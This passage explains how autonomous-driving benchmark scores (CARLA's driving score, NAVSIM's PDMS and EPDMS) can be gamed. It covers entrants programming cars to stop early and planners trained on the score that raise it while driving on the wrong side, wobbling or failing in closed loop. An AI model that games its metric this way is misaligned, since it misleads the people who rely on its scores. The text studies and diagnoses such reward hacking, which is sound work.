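Real entrants were well above that level. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) measured 1.21 vehicle collisions per kilometre for TransFuser++ on CARLA's official training routes, which average 8.67 km. At that rate, the formula gives a best stopping distance of 2.1 km. A car that stopped there would score 8.8, compared with 1.5 for finishing the route.

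### What two entrants did and what they gained

TransFuser++ drives using camera and laser data. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared it for the 2024 CARLA challenge, where it came second in the track for cars without a detailed map. The team estimated that infractions multiplied its penalty factor by 0.43 per kilometre and calculated a best stopping distance of 1.18 km. Because the inputs to this calculation were only estimates, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km, measured with the car's speed sensor.

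Their calculation differs slightly from the one above because it gives every drive the average number of infractions. In reality some drives have fewer by chance, and under a product formula those drives raise the average score a good deal. For the car with r = 0.5, their method would give a stopping distance of 3.9 km instead of 5 km.

Zimmerlin and colleagues also ran the car with and without the stopping rule on the 20 official validation routes, which are longer still. They repeated the test with a version trained without data from the town where these routes lie. Each row averages three evaluations under the 2.0 formula.

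| Training data | Stops early? | Route completion (%) | Infraction penalty | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Without the test town | No | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Without the test town | Yes | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by 5.3 in the first pair and by 3.5 in the second, although the car drove no better and left almost nine tenths of the route undriven. It stopped before the end of the first quarter of the route, so it never reached a minimum-speed check.

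CarLLaVA, which uses only a camera, won the same track of the challenge. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024) disclosed a similar rule in *CarLLaVA*. The car stopped after a set distance, but only once its steering was close to straight, so that it would not stop in the middle of a junction where other vehicles could hit it. The team submitted the car to the official test server with four different stopping distances.

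| Stopping distance (m) | DS |
|---|---|
| 1,300 | 3.93 |
| 1,800 | 4.49 |
| 2,100 | 6.87 |
| 2,400 | 6.35 |

The difference between the last two rows is no more than chance. Renz and colleagues submitted each of those settings three times and got average scores of 5.87 and 5.8, with standard deviations of 0.81 and 0.87. They report no CarLLaVA run without a stopping rule, so the gain from stopping early is unknown. The scores do show that moving the stopping point by less than a kilometre could affect the result as much as a substantial change to the controller. For comparison, TransFuser++ scored 5.18 in the same track.

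It is less clear how many others used the strategy. Zimmerlin and colleagues note that every good entry completed less than 18.1 per cent of its routes on average, and infer that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. But low route completion is weak evidence of a deliberate rule. In their own tests, a controller called UniAD had no stopping rule but drove so badly that it completed only 1.42 per cent of the validation routes.

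The strategy worked only on long routes. *CarLLaVA*'s successor, *SimLingo* (2025), includes results for the same controller on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with routes of about 150 metres. The controller scored 85.94 there, and stopping early would not have raised its score, because a car rarely has time for a second infraction on such a short route.

### Why a fixed stopping distance no longer pays

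The table repeats the example of the car with one vehicle collision every two kilometres. For version 2.1, the calculation uses c = 0.7 and averages the penalty over all possible numbers of collisions. The number of collisions follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for independent events that occur at a constant rate.

| Stops after (km) | Expected DS, version 2.0 | Expected DS, version 2.1 |
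|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| 7.5 | 19.3 | 28.1 |
| 8.67 (finish) | 17.7 | 28.9 |

Under the new formula, the expected score keeps rising to the end of the route. This does not depend on the particular numbers. For pedestrian collisions, where c = 1, the expected score works out as

DS = 100 × (1 − e^(−rx)) / (rL)

which rises with x however large r is. A similar proof covers any mixture of the listed infractions, because none of their coefficients is above 1. For a car with constant infraction rates that decides in advance where to stop, the organisers' claim that early stopping no longer works is therefore correct.

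The example's constant infraction rate is a strong assumption. Koran and colleagues found that collisions often lead to other problems, since the crashed car may block the road, exceed a scenario's time limit or leave its lane. If infractions become more frequent as the drive goes on, stopping early raised the score under version 2.0 even more than the example suggests.

Stopping can also be worthwhile under version 2.1 when some parts of a route are much riskier than others. Suppose a car drives faultlessly for 90 per cent of a route, then reaches a junction where it always hits another vehicle. Stopping before the junction scores 90, and driving on to the end scores 59. The test routes are secret, so entrants cannot program such a stop in advance, but a car could in principle recognise a kind of situation it handles badly and stop.

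### A car that knows its own record

Under version 2.0, each further vehicle collision removed 40 per cent of the remaining score, so the best stopping distance did not depend on earlier collisions. It was 5 km for a car with no collisions and for a car with six, so a controller only had to count distance to know when to stop.

Under version 2.1, the first vehicle collision removes 41 per cent of the score, the second removes 29 per cent of what is left, and the third 23 per cent. A car with a clean record therefore has the most to lose by driving on. Suppose the car in the example has reached 5 km without an infraction. If it stops, it scores 57.7. If it drives the remaining 3.67 km, the possible results are:

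| Collisions in the last 3.67 km | Probability | DS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100 |
| One | 29% | 58.8 |
| Two or more | 55% | 41.7 or less |

The average is 52.5, about 5 points less than the car would score by stopping. The new formula therefore still gives a car that keeps track of its record an incentive to stop early, although it has removed that incentive for a car that ignores its record.

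The remaining incentive to stop early is small in this example. Only 8 per cent of drives reach 5 km without a collision, so stopping there only when the record is clean raises the average score by about 0.4 points. Under the old formula, stopping at 5 km gained 3.5 points. The car would also have to detect whether its record was clean. The permitted sensors include an accelerometer, which should register most collisions, but a car that ran a red light because it failed to detect the light would also fail to detect the violation.

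*PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of how learned planners fail in CARLA, points out that a car could also respond to a crash by standing still until the scenario times out and the simulator removes the other vehicles. The timeout adds 0.4 to the sum in the denominator and hitting another vehicle adds 0.7, so waiting lowers the score less than another collision would. But the program may end the route first, because it counts a car as blocked after three minutes and a scenario times out only after four.

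### Old and new scores

The organisers kept the routes and scenarios the same but advise against comparing 2.0 results with 2.1 results. The new formula usually penalises infractions less, but a car that finishes with one vehicle collision scores 60 under version 2.0 and 58.8 under version 2.1. With three vehicle collisions, it scores 21.6 under 2.0 and 32.3 under 2.1.

The change can also reverse a ranking. A car that commits no infractions but stops after 30 per cent of the route scores 30 under both formulas. Under version 2.0 it ranks above the car that finished with three collisions, but under version 2.1 it ranks below that car.

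No fixed rule can convert the old leaderboard entries. Someone with the list of infractions for each route could recalculate the score of a car that kept driving. But if a car stopped on purpose, its list ends at the stopping point, so the recalculated score would not show how the car would have handled the rest of the route.

Both formulas remain in use. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous situations, adopted the 2.1 penalty. *BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that also process language, still multiplies the penalties. It reports results on Longest6 v2, the set of 1 to 2 km routes on which Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL. There is little reason to stop early on routes this short, because even on a 2 km route, stopping early raises the score under the product formula only if the car has more than 1.25 vehicle collisions per kilometre.

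*PlanT 2.0* uses the product formula for short routes. For long routes it uses a normalised score that Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed before the organisers changed the rules. This score multiplies route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometre rather than total infractions, so a car with a steady infraction rate always gains by driving further. On the validation routes, the TransFuser++ that drove on has a normalised score of 4.94, while the one that stopped early has only about 2, even though its DS was five times as high.

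## What happens when the benchmark score becomes the reward

CARLA entrants had to work out by calculation and trial where stopping would raise DS. With PDMS, a learning algorithm can search for higher scores by itself. PDMS grades one short plan at a time, so a program can score many plans for the same scene and compare them.

Many planners of 2025 and 2026 train on PDMS or a close variant. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLOVER* that a plan close to the recorded human path may still leave the road, while a plan further from it may be safe and score well. Training on the score instead of on closeness to that path removes this mismatch.

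Using the benchmark score as the reward can also widen the gap between the score and the intended driving. A planner that copies people drives on the correct side of the road because people do, whether or not the score has a term for it. Once an algorithm adjusts the planner to raise PDMS, the planner keeps that habit only if PDMS or some other part of the training supports it.

Planners use the score in several ways:

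- ReCogDrive and NoRD use PDMS itself as the training reward.
- Qwen-Drive changes the weights on progress, time to collision and comfort from 5, 5 and 2 to 6, 4 and 2, and adds a reward for staying near the human path.
- GTRS-Dense learns from score labels instead of expert driving.
- TOAD leaves the trained planner unchanged and searches for plans with a higher predicted PDMS at the moment of driving.

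The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that most reinforcement learning methods in this area combine several sources of reward. It lists designing rewards that reflect driving quality among the central open problems.

A high PDMS is also a risky target because, as *FlowR2A* points out, the best plans tend to lie close to the limits that the gates enforce. Suppose a plan scores 0.92 and a more aggressive version raises ego progress by 0.05. This adds 0.05 × 5/12, or about 0.02, to the score, but if the aggressive version puts a wheel off the road, its score falls to zero. The extra progress is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2 percentage points to the risk of leaving the road. Without special refinements, setting a higher target reward for the FlowR2A planner made its overall performance worse.

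### One training loop, step by step

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, built their planner in three stages. A model that processes images and language first learned about driving from 3.1 million questions and answers. A second network, the diffusion planner, then learned to produce a path by starting from random points and removing the randomness in steps. It learned this by copying human drivers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the diffusion planner as follows:

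1. The planner proposes a group of different plans for one recorded scene.
2. NAVSIM simulates each plan and calculates its PDMS, which becomes the reward r.
3. The program compares each plan with its group by calculating the advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely.
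5. An imitation term pulls the planner back towards its own earlier version, the one that had only copied people.

If four plans in a group score 0.92, 0.58, 0.46 and 0, their mean is 0.49 and their standard deviation is 0.33, so their advantages are 1.3, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.5. Training then makes the planner more likely to produce the plan that scored 0.92 and less likely to produce the one that scored 0.

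Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores in a group are. In a group of two plans that score 0.92 and 0.93, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. In easy scenes, where every plan is safe, a tiny gain in progress can therefore influence the planner as strongly as avoiding a crash does in other scenes. Plans that tie on PDMS get the same advantage, however different they would feel to a passenger.

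Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6. Drivable-area compliance rose from 95.1 to 97.8 and progress from 81.1 to 83.5, while the collision score barely changed, from 98.3 to 98.2. The result depended on the weight of the imitation term. The planner reached 89.6 with a weight of 0.01. With 0.001, training collapsed and PDMS fell to 85.9, below the starting point. With 0.1, the planner stayed too close to its earlier version and reached 88.6.

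The paper describes the resulting plans as safer and more human-like, based mainly on PDMS and its components, which the training had just raised. Li and colleagues would have preferred a simulator in which other traffic responds to the car, but considered one very hard to build.

### From a plan to a score

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested what such gains are worth. They took released planners, compared versions from before and after optimisation, and measured aspects of driving that PDMS omits or measures coarsely. They retrained nothing. They describe scoring as a chain of four stages:

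| Stage | What happens to a plan in NAVSIM |
|---|---|
| Execution | A tracking controller steers a simulated car along the plan |
| Measurement | The program reads off quantities such as distance, acceleration and jerk |
| Subscore mapping | Each quantity becomes a number between 0 and 1, often by a threshold |
| Aggregation | The PDMS formula combines the subscores |

A difference between two plans affects the score only if it survives all four stages. For a single measured quantity D and its subscore c, the effect of a small change in D on the score S is

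∂S/∂D = ∂S/∂c × dc/dD

The first factor is zero if the formula gives the subscore no weight. The second is zero if D changes without crossing a threshold. The controller may also remove the difference before anyone measures it. Zhu and colleagues call these three possibilities blind spots. They tested each one on plans they had deliberately altered and on the output of optimised planners.

### Omission: driving on the wrong side

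NAVSIM calculates a subscore for driving direction, but PDMS gives it a weight of zero. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 difficult scenes, in which both paths avoided collisions, stayed on the drivable surface, made nearly the same progress and had the same subscores for time to collision and comfort. They used the map to confirm that the shifted path ran against the direction of traffic.

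The shifted paths covered an average of 8.80 metres in the wrong direction, but the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wrong-way paths would have scored 0.278 lower if direction had a weight of 5, the same as progress, and 0.797 lower if direction were a gate.

This proves that a planner could drive the wrong way without lowering its PDMS, but not that training on PDMS teaches it to. Results for the optimised planners were mixed. Direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967 in the 2-billion-parameter version of ReCogDrive and from 0.980 to 0.974 in the 8-billion-parameter version, but rose from 0.946 to 0.963 in NoRD.

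The effect is easier to examine in TOAD's search because the planner's parameters stay fixed. On the difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD doesn't automatically select that candidate, because its search also penalises discomfort and distance from a reference plan. The plans it selected kept more of their direction compliance. A later version of TOAD includes direction in its target, and its compliance rose slightly during search, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

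### Thresholds: comfort that almost never fails

Plans failed the all-or-nothing comfort test in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 per cent. One of the test's six checks can't fail, because the simulated car's motion model always sets sideways acceleration to zero. For the human drivers and two versions of the planner DiffusionDrive, even the check closest to failing averaged about a third of its limit. Most plans could therefore become considerably rougher without failing the test.

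Such wide limits produce many ties. DiffusionDriveV2 chooses among 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes more than one candidate had the highest PDMS. About 147 candidates tied on average. They differed greatly in heading jitter, a measure of how much a planned path wobbles. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues took the heading θ of each segment between planned positions and added up

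|θ₃ − 2θ₂ + θ₁| + |θ₄ − 2θ₃ + θ₂| + …

A steady curve with headings of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians has a jitter of 0, while a zigzag with headings of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 radians has 0.4. Among the tied candidates, jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29.

Plan-R1, a planner trained for nuPlan, shows a similar effect in the car's actual motion. Its reward resembles CLS and treats comfort as a threshold. Reinforcement learning raised its CLS from 0.855 to 0.889 in recorded traffic and from 0.810 to 0.877 in reactive traffic. The average peak in forward or backward jerk also rose, from 0.765 to 0.901 m/s³ in recorded traffic and from 0.845 to 1.051 m/s³ in reactive traffic. These values are all far below the comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³, so a passenger might not mind the change. The planner also kept to the speed limit more often, and its plans wobbled less.

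When Zhu and colleagues replaced the threshold with each of three sliding scales, DiffusionDriveV2 kept between 65 and 98 per cent of its advantage over DiffusionDrive. Comfort accounts for only 2 of the 12 points in the weighted average, and the program still measures it after the controller has smoothed the path.

### Execution: the controller smooths the plan

NAVSIM's tracking controller, a linear quadratic regulator, balances following the plan closely against keeping its steering and speed corrections small, so the simulated car doesn't follow every wobble in the plan. Reinforcement learning raised the peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive model's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

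If the controller removes most of the roughness, smoothing the plan beforehand should hardly affect the score. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with two tests. First, they replaced each inner point of DiffusionDriveV2's plans with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which removed 70 to 74 per cent of the heading jitter. PDMS changed by −0.003 on one set of scenes and +0.007 on another, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Second, they smoothed the planned speeds of the optimised Qwen-Drive without changing its paths. This cut the sharpest planned change of speed from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² and changed PDMS by −0.0002.

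Smoothing a plan is part of the controller's job, and Zhu and colleagues say that a planner and controller working well together are not a benchmark failure. The problem is crediting the planner alone, because PDMS doesn't show whether the plan was already smooth or the controller smoothed it.

### Where score and driving improved together

The table compares each planner before and after optimisation on about 12,000 NAVSIM scenes. Tracking distance is the largest gap, in metres, between the planned position and the position the simulated car reached.

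| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter | Tracking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
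| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 1.16 → 1.11 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

In both versions of ReCogDrive and in DiffusionDriveV2, the score rose and every other measure in the table got worse. The DiffusionDriveV2 comparison is between two releases, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. Qwen-Drive, GTRS-Dense and TOAD have mixed results. TOAD's gain in PDMS, Qwen-Drive's change in direction compliance, GTRS-Dense's change in jitter and NoRD's change in tracking distance are all too small to distinguish from chance.

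Like ReCogDrive, NoRD was trained with PDMS as the reward, and it improved on most of the measures. Unlike ReCogDrive, it can choose only from a fixed list of paths derived from human driving, which may rule out ragged plans. It also started from a much lower score, so it had more room for ordinary improvement. Even after training, NoRD had a lower PDMS and more jitter than ReCogDrive had before reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues offer the fixed list only as a possible explanation, because nobody has compared NoRD trained with the list and without it.

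NoRD also illustrates how a subscore can rise for an unexpected reason. Its progress score rose by 0.091, but its plans became slower and shorter. PDMS counts progress as zero if the plan fails a gate, so

average progress = share of plans that pass the gates × average progress of those plans

The share of plans that passed rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent, while progress among the passing plans stayed at about 0.85. NoRD did improve, by staying on the road more often, but the subscore's name suggests that it made more progress.

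### Adding terms to the score

NAVSIM's second version replaced PDMS with the Extended PDM Score, EPDMS. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, its formula is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

Driving-direction compliance (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC) are now gates. Lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds, not counting junctions. History comfort (HC) applies the comfort limits to both the plan and the recorded motion before it. Extended comfort (EC) is 0 if the simulated motions from two successive plans differ too much over the period they share. A plan loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene.

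Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with the new formula, leaving out the comparison between successive plans, which needs a separate test.

| Planner | Gain in PDMS | Gain in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| TOAD | 0.001 | −0.003 |
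| NoRD | 0.108 | 0.097 |

ReCogDrive kept about half of its gain, and Qwen-Drive and NoRD kept most of theirs. DiffusionDriveV2 lost almost all of its advantage, and its history comfort score fell from 0.984 to 0.891. A component score could fall even when the total rose, as in the smaller ReCogDrive, where lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802.

The official EPDMS test runs a planner in two stages, first on 450 original scenes and then on 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts from other positions. The test includes extended comfort, which fell sharply for three of the four planners that Zhu and colleagues tested on it.

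| Planner | Extended comfort, original scenes | Extended comfort, synthetic scenes | Combined EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.764 → 0.329 | 0.688 → 0.310 | 0.278 → 0.270 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.769 → 0.204 | 0.680 → 0.153 | 0.263 → 0.255 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.813 → 0.342 | 0.647 → 0.351 | 0.303 → 0.306 |
| NoRD | 0.604 → 0.653 | 0.525 → 0.563 | 0.178 → 0.257 |

The change in combined EPDMS is indistinguishable from zero for both versions of ReCogDrive and for Qwen-Drive, although their PDMS on the same 450 scenes rose by 0.063 to 0.105. This is partly because EPDMS uses a broader formula, and partly because the planners in the two-stage test work from computer-rendered images, even for the original scenes, and so produce different plans than they do from real images. NoRD's combined EPDMS clearly improved, but only to about the level ReCogDrive had reached before reinforcement learning.

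A broader score can also become a target. Ang and colleagues report 94.5 out of 100 for PDMS and 90.4 for EPDMS. When several plans have nearly equal predicted scores, an optional step for EPDMS chooses one close to a steady reference plan, because extended comfort depends on consistency between successive plans. They also warn that maximising a learned prediction of the score can exploit the predictor's errors, so their training moves the planner only gradually towards plans with higher predicted scores.

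### When the car has to live with its plans

In NAVSIM's basic test, a planner makes one plan and gets no new observations as the car follows it. Zhu and colleagues also tested the planners in World Engine, a simulator that renders new camera images from the car's current position. There, the planner makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. The test uses 288 difficult scenes, selected because another planner had failed on them. The surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

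Each planner ran twice. In one run, NAVSIM's tracking controller drove the car along each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator set the car to exactly the position and speed the plan specified for half a second later. The released version of World Engine uses playback. Everything else was the same, including the first plan in every scene.

| Planner | PDMS with the controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
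|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

With the controller, optimisation helped every planner, and it helped most of them more than in the one-plan test on the same kind of scenes. With playback, it made both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive much worse. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive's car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

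The damage builds up over repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues made the car follow Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the optimised planner's score by only 0.005. When the planner could replan, its successive plans conflicted. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6 per cent of the optimised planner's plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan, made half a second later, usually replaced the slowdown with a higher speed.

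An invented example shows how a car can accelerate while nearly every plan says to slow down. At the start, the plan is to travel at 5 m/s after half a second and 4.5 m/s after one second. Half a second later the car is travelling at 5 m/s, and its new plan sets 7 m/s for the moment when the old plan had 4.5. The change in the car's speed is the sum of the old plan's intended change and the revision:

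(4.5 − 5) + (7 − 4.5) = +2 m/s

If the new plan also includes a slowdown after that moment, the next plan can remove it the same way. In the real runs, the average revision was +2.18 m/s for the optimised Qwen-Drive and −0.26 m/s for its imitation-trained version. All seven revisions in a drive were upward in 196 scenes for the optimised version and in one scene for the imitation-trained version. In a scene chosen to illustrate the problem, the optimised version sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s within four seconds and left the road. The imitation-trained version stopped first, then drove on towards the same junction and was still on the road after 14 seconds.

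ReCogDrive failed in a different way. Some of its plans moved the car forward and then back, by more than half a metre each way, within a second. Before reinforcement learning, 13 of the smaller version's 2,288 plans did this during playback, and afterwards 528 did. In the one-plan test on ordinary NAVSIM scenes, only 31 of the optimised version's 12,146 plans had this fault. Training had given the planner no practice with the situations its own plans led to.

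### What could explain the reversal

A natural explanation, which Zhu and colleagues consider possible but do not claim, is that reinforcement learning left the planners free to produce motion that the controller would filter out, and that this motion lowered the scores once playback removed the filter. They have not isolated which part of the motion matters, or shown that training selected it. In the matched runs, Qwen-Drive's upward speed revisions averaged +2.17 m/s with playback and +0.58 m/s with the controller, but this does not establish that the revisions caused the lower scores.

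Some of the evidence also fits the explanation poorly. If training had made plans harder to follow in general, the tracking distance should have grown in every planner that failed under playback. It grew in ReCogDrive but shrank in Qwen-Drive, which lost the most. It also grew slightly in TOAD, which gained under both methods.

Playback is also less realistic than the controller, because no real car can jump to exactly the position and speed that a plan specifies. These planners might therefore still drive well in a car with a suitable controller, despite the losses. But the losses do show that the gain depends on both the planner and the controller, so a manufacturer with a different controller would have to measure it again. Earlier playback runs with reacting traffic gave similar results, with losses of 0.179 to 0.358 for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive and gains for NoRD and TOAD. All the runs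 lasted four seconds. Each used a single released version of the planner, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the World Engine technical report (2026) had already found that gains from this kind of training in the one-plan test do not always carry over to closed-loop driving. Their own experiment shows that whether the gains carry over can depend on how the plans are executed.

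### Whether NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop results

Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about PDMS by comparing different planners instead of versions of the same one. They collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark of short routes with traffic that reacts to the car.

| Planner | PDMS | NC | EP | DS on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
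| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The two rankings are very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). Older open-loop tests measured the distance between the planned path and the human one, which was a poor guide to DS. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven planners, although the figures they print give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

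Progress predicted the ranking better than any other single subscore, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Most collision scores fell between 98 and 99, so they did little to distinguish the planners. Multiplying the subscores for avoiding collisions (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC) and progress (EP) predicted the ranking as well as the full PDMS formula did.

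SafeDrive is the main exception. It had the best subscores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but ranked only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which CARLA penalises as slow driving. This is doubtful because, in their own data, SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight planners, and the version of DS they used reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it. Scores also varied by about 5 points between repeated runs of the same planner, so chance may have affected some of the closer rankings.

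A high correlation across planners is compatible with the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured. A planner that perceives the road well and chooses sensible speeds will tend to do well on both benchmarks, so PDMS can rank planners correctly even if training a planner on PDMS raises its score without improving its driving. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim and warn that the relation may differ within one design and across designs.

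Training on the score doesn't necessarily break the correlation either. According to *FlowR2A*, Hydra-MDP and DriveSuprim learned from simulated rewards, and both fit the general pattern. Like NoRD, they choose from a fixed list of paths. This fits the idea that such a list protects a planner from the worst side effects, but the three planners differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

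In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used neither PDMS nor human paths as training targets. They first trained a teacher by having it drive among copies of itself, with rewards based on factors such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. A camera-based planner then learned from the teacher in situations that the planner's own driving had produced. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, this planner scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a planner of the same design trained on human paths. On the hardest scenes, however, it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the planner trained on human paths.

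## How a mismatch is detected

Zhu and colleagues found wrong-way driving and wobbling plans by measuring what PDMS leaves out, but other teams had already trained and released the planners. Designers can find some mismatches much earlier by testing the reward on paper before training, and others by logging both reward and score during training. A finished policy allows the most tests, but by then a faulty reward has already used up the training time.

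### Eight checks on paper

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for rewards, and the checks also work on evaluation scores. A reward or score that fails any of the first five is faulty, but failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for habits instead of outcomes, without a guarantee that the best policies stay the same |
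| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people would rank one way and the formula ranks the other way |
| 3. Indifference point | A crash rate that people would not accept but at which driving still earns more than parking |
| 4. Learnable loophole | A pattern of bad driving in a trained policy that earns it extra reward |
| 5. Missing term | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the formula |
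| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | A reward that the designer adjusted until one learning algorithm did well |
| 8. Incomplete description | No record of the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending a drive |

Knox and colleagues classified a missing term as a warning in the 2021 version of their paper and as a failure in the 2023 journal version.

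The fourth check needs a trained policy, and the seventh concerns how the designer arrived at the reward. The others need only the reward formula and a few facts about the task, such as the route length and time limit.

### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, the designer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the reward for each. Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the route and then crashes. They presume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car.

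One of the rewards they tested comes from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the CARLA simulator in 2017. At each step the car receives

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where Δ means the change since the previous step. The distance travelled along the route, d, is in metres and the speed, v, is in km/h. Collision damage, c, runs from 0 to 1, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the oncoming lane. A drive ends when the car crashes, arrives or runs out of time. The time limit is what the car would need at 10 km/h, or six minutes for a 1 km route.

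| Drive on a 1 km route | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely at 60 km/h | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway at 60 km/h, in the oncoming lane | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| Crawls safely at 4 km/h until time runs out | 400 + 0.2 | 400.2 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |

Knox and colleagues calculated all of these returns except the one for the crawling car, which follows from the same formula. People might disagree about whether crawling at 4 km/h is better than staying parked, but few would rank the crash above both. The formula deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, the same amount the car earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

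This check shows that a fault exists but not how much harm it will do. The same reward is twice as high for a safe arrival as for a crash halfway, so a policy that can drive well still gets more reward by avoiding the crash. The fault matters more for a policy that drives badly, or one that can make more progress by taking a small risk.

### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward can score parking above crashing and still give a higher score to a policy that crashes far too often than to one that stays parked. The designer can check for this by calculating the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same. Suppose a reward adds 1 point per metre and subtracts 500 per collision. A parked car earns 0, and a car that crashes once every d metres earns d − 500 points for every d metres it drives. The indifference point is therefore one crash every 500 metres,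 and any policy that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by parking.

When a reward has more terms, the designer needs the returns of three drives: a safe arrival, a crash and a parked car. The number of safe arrivals that make up for one crash is

N = (parked − crash) / (arrival − parked)

Knox and colleagues assume the crash happens halfway along the route, so the distance per collision at the indifference point is (N + 0.5) × route length.

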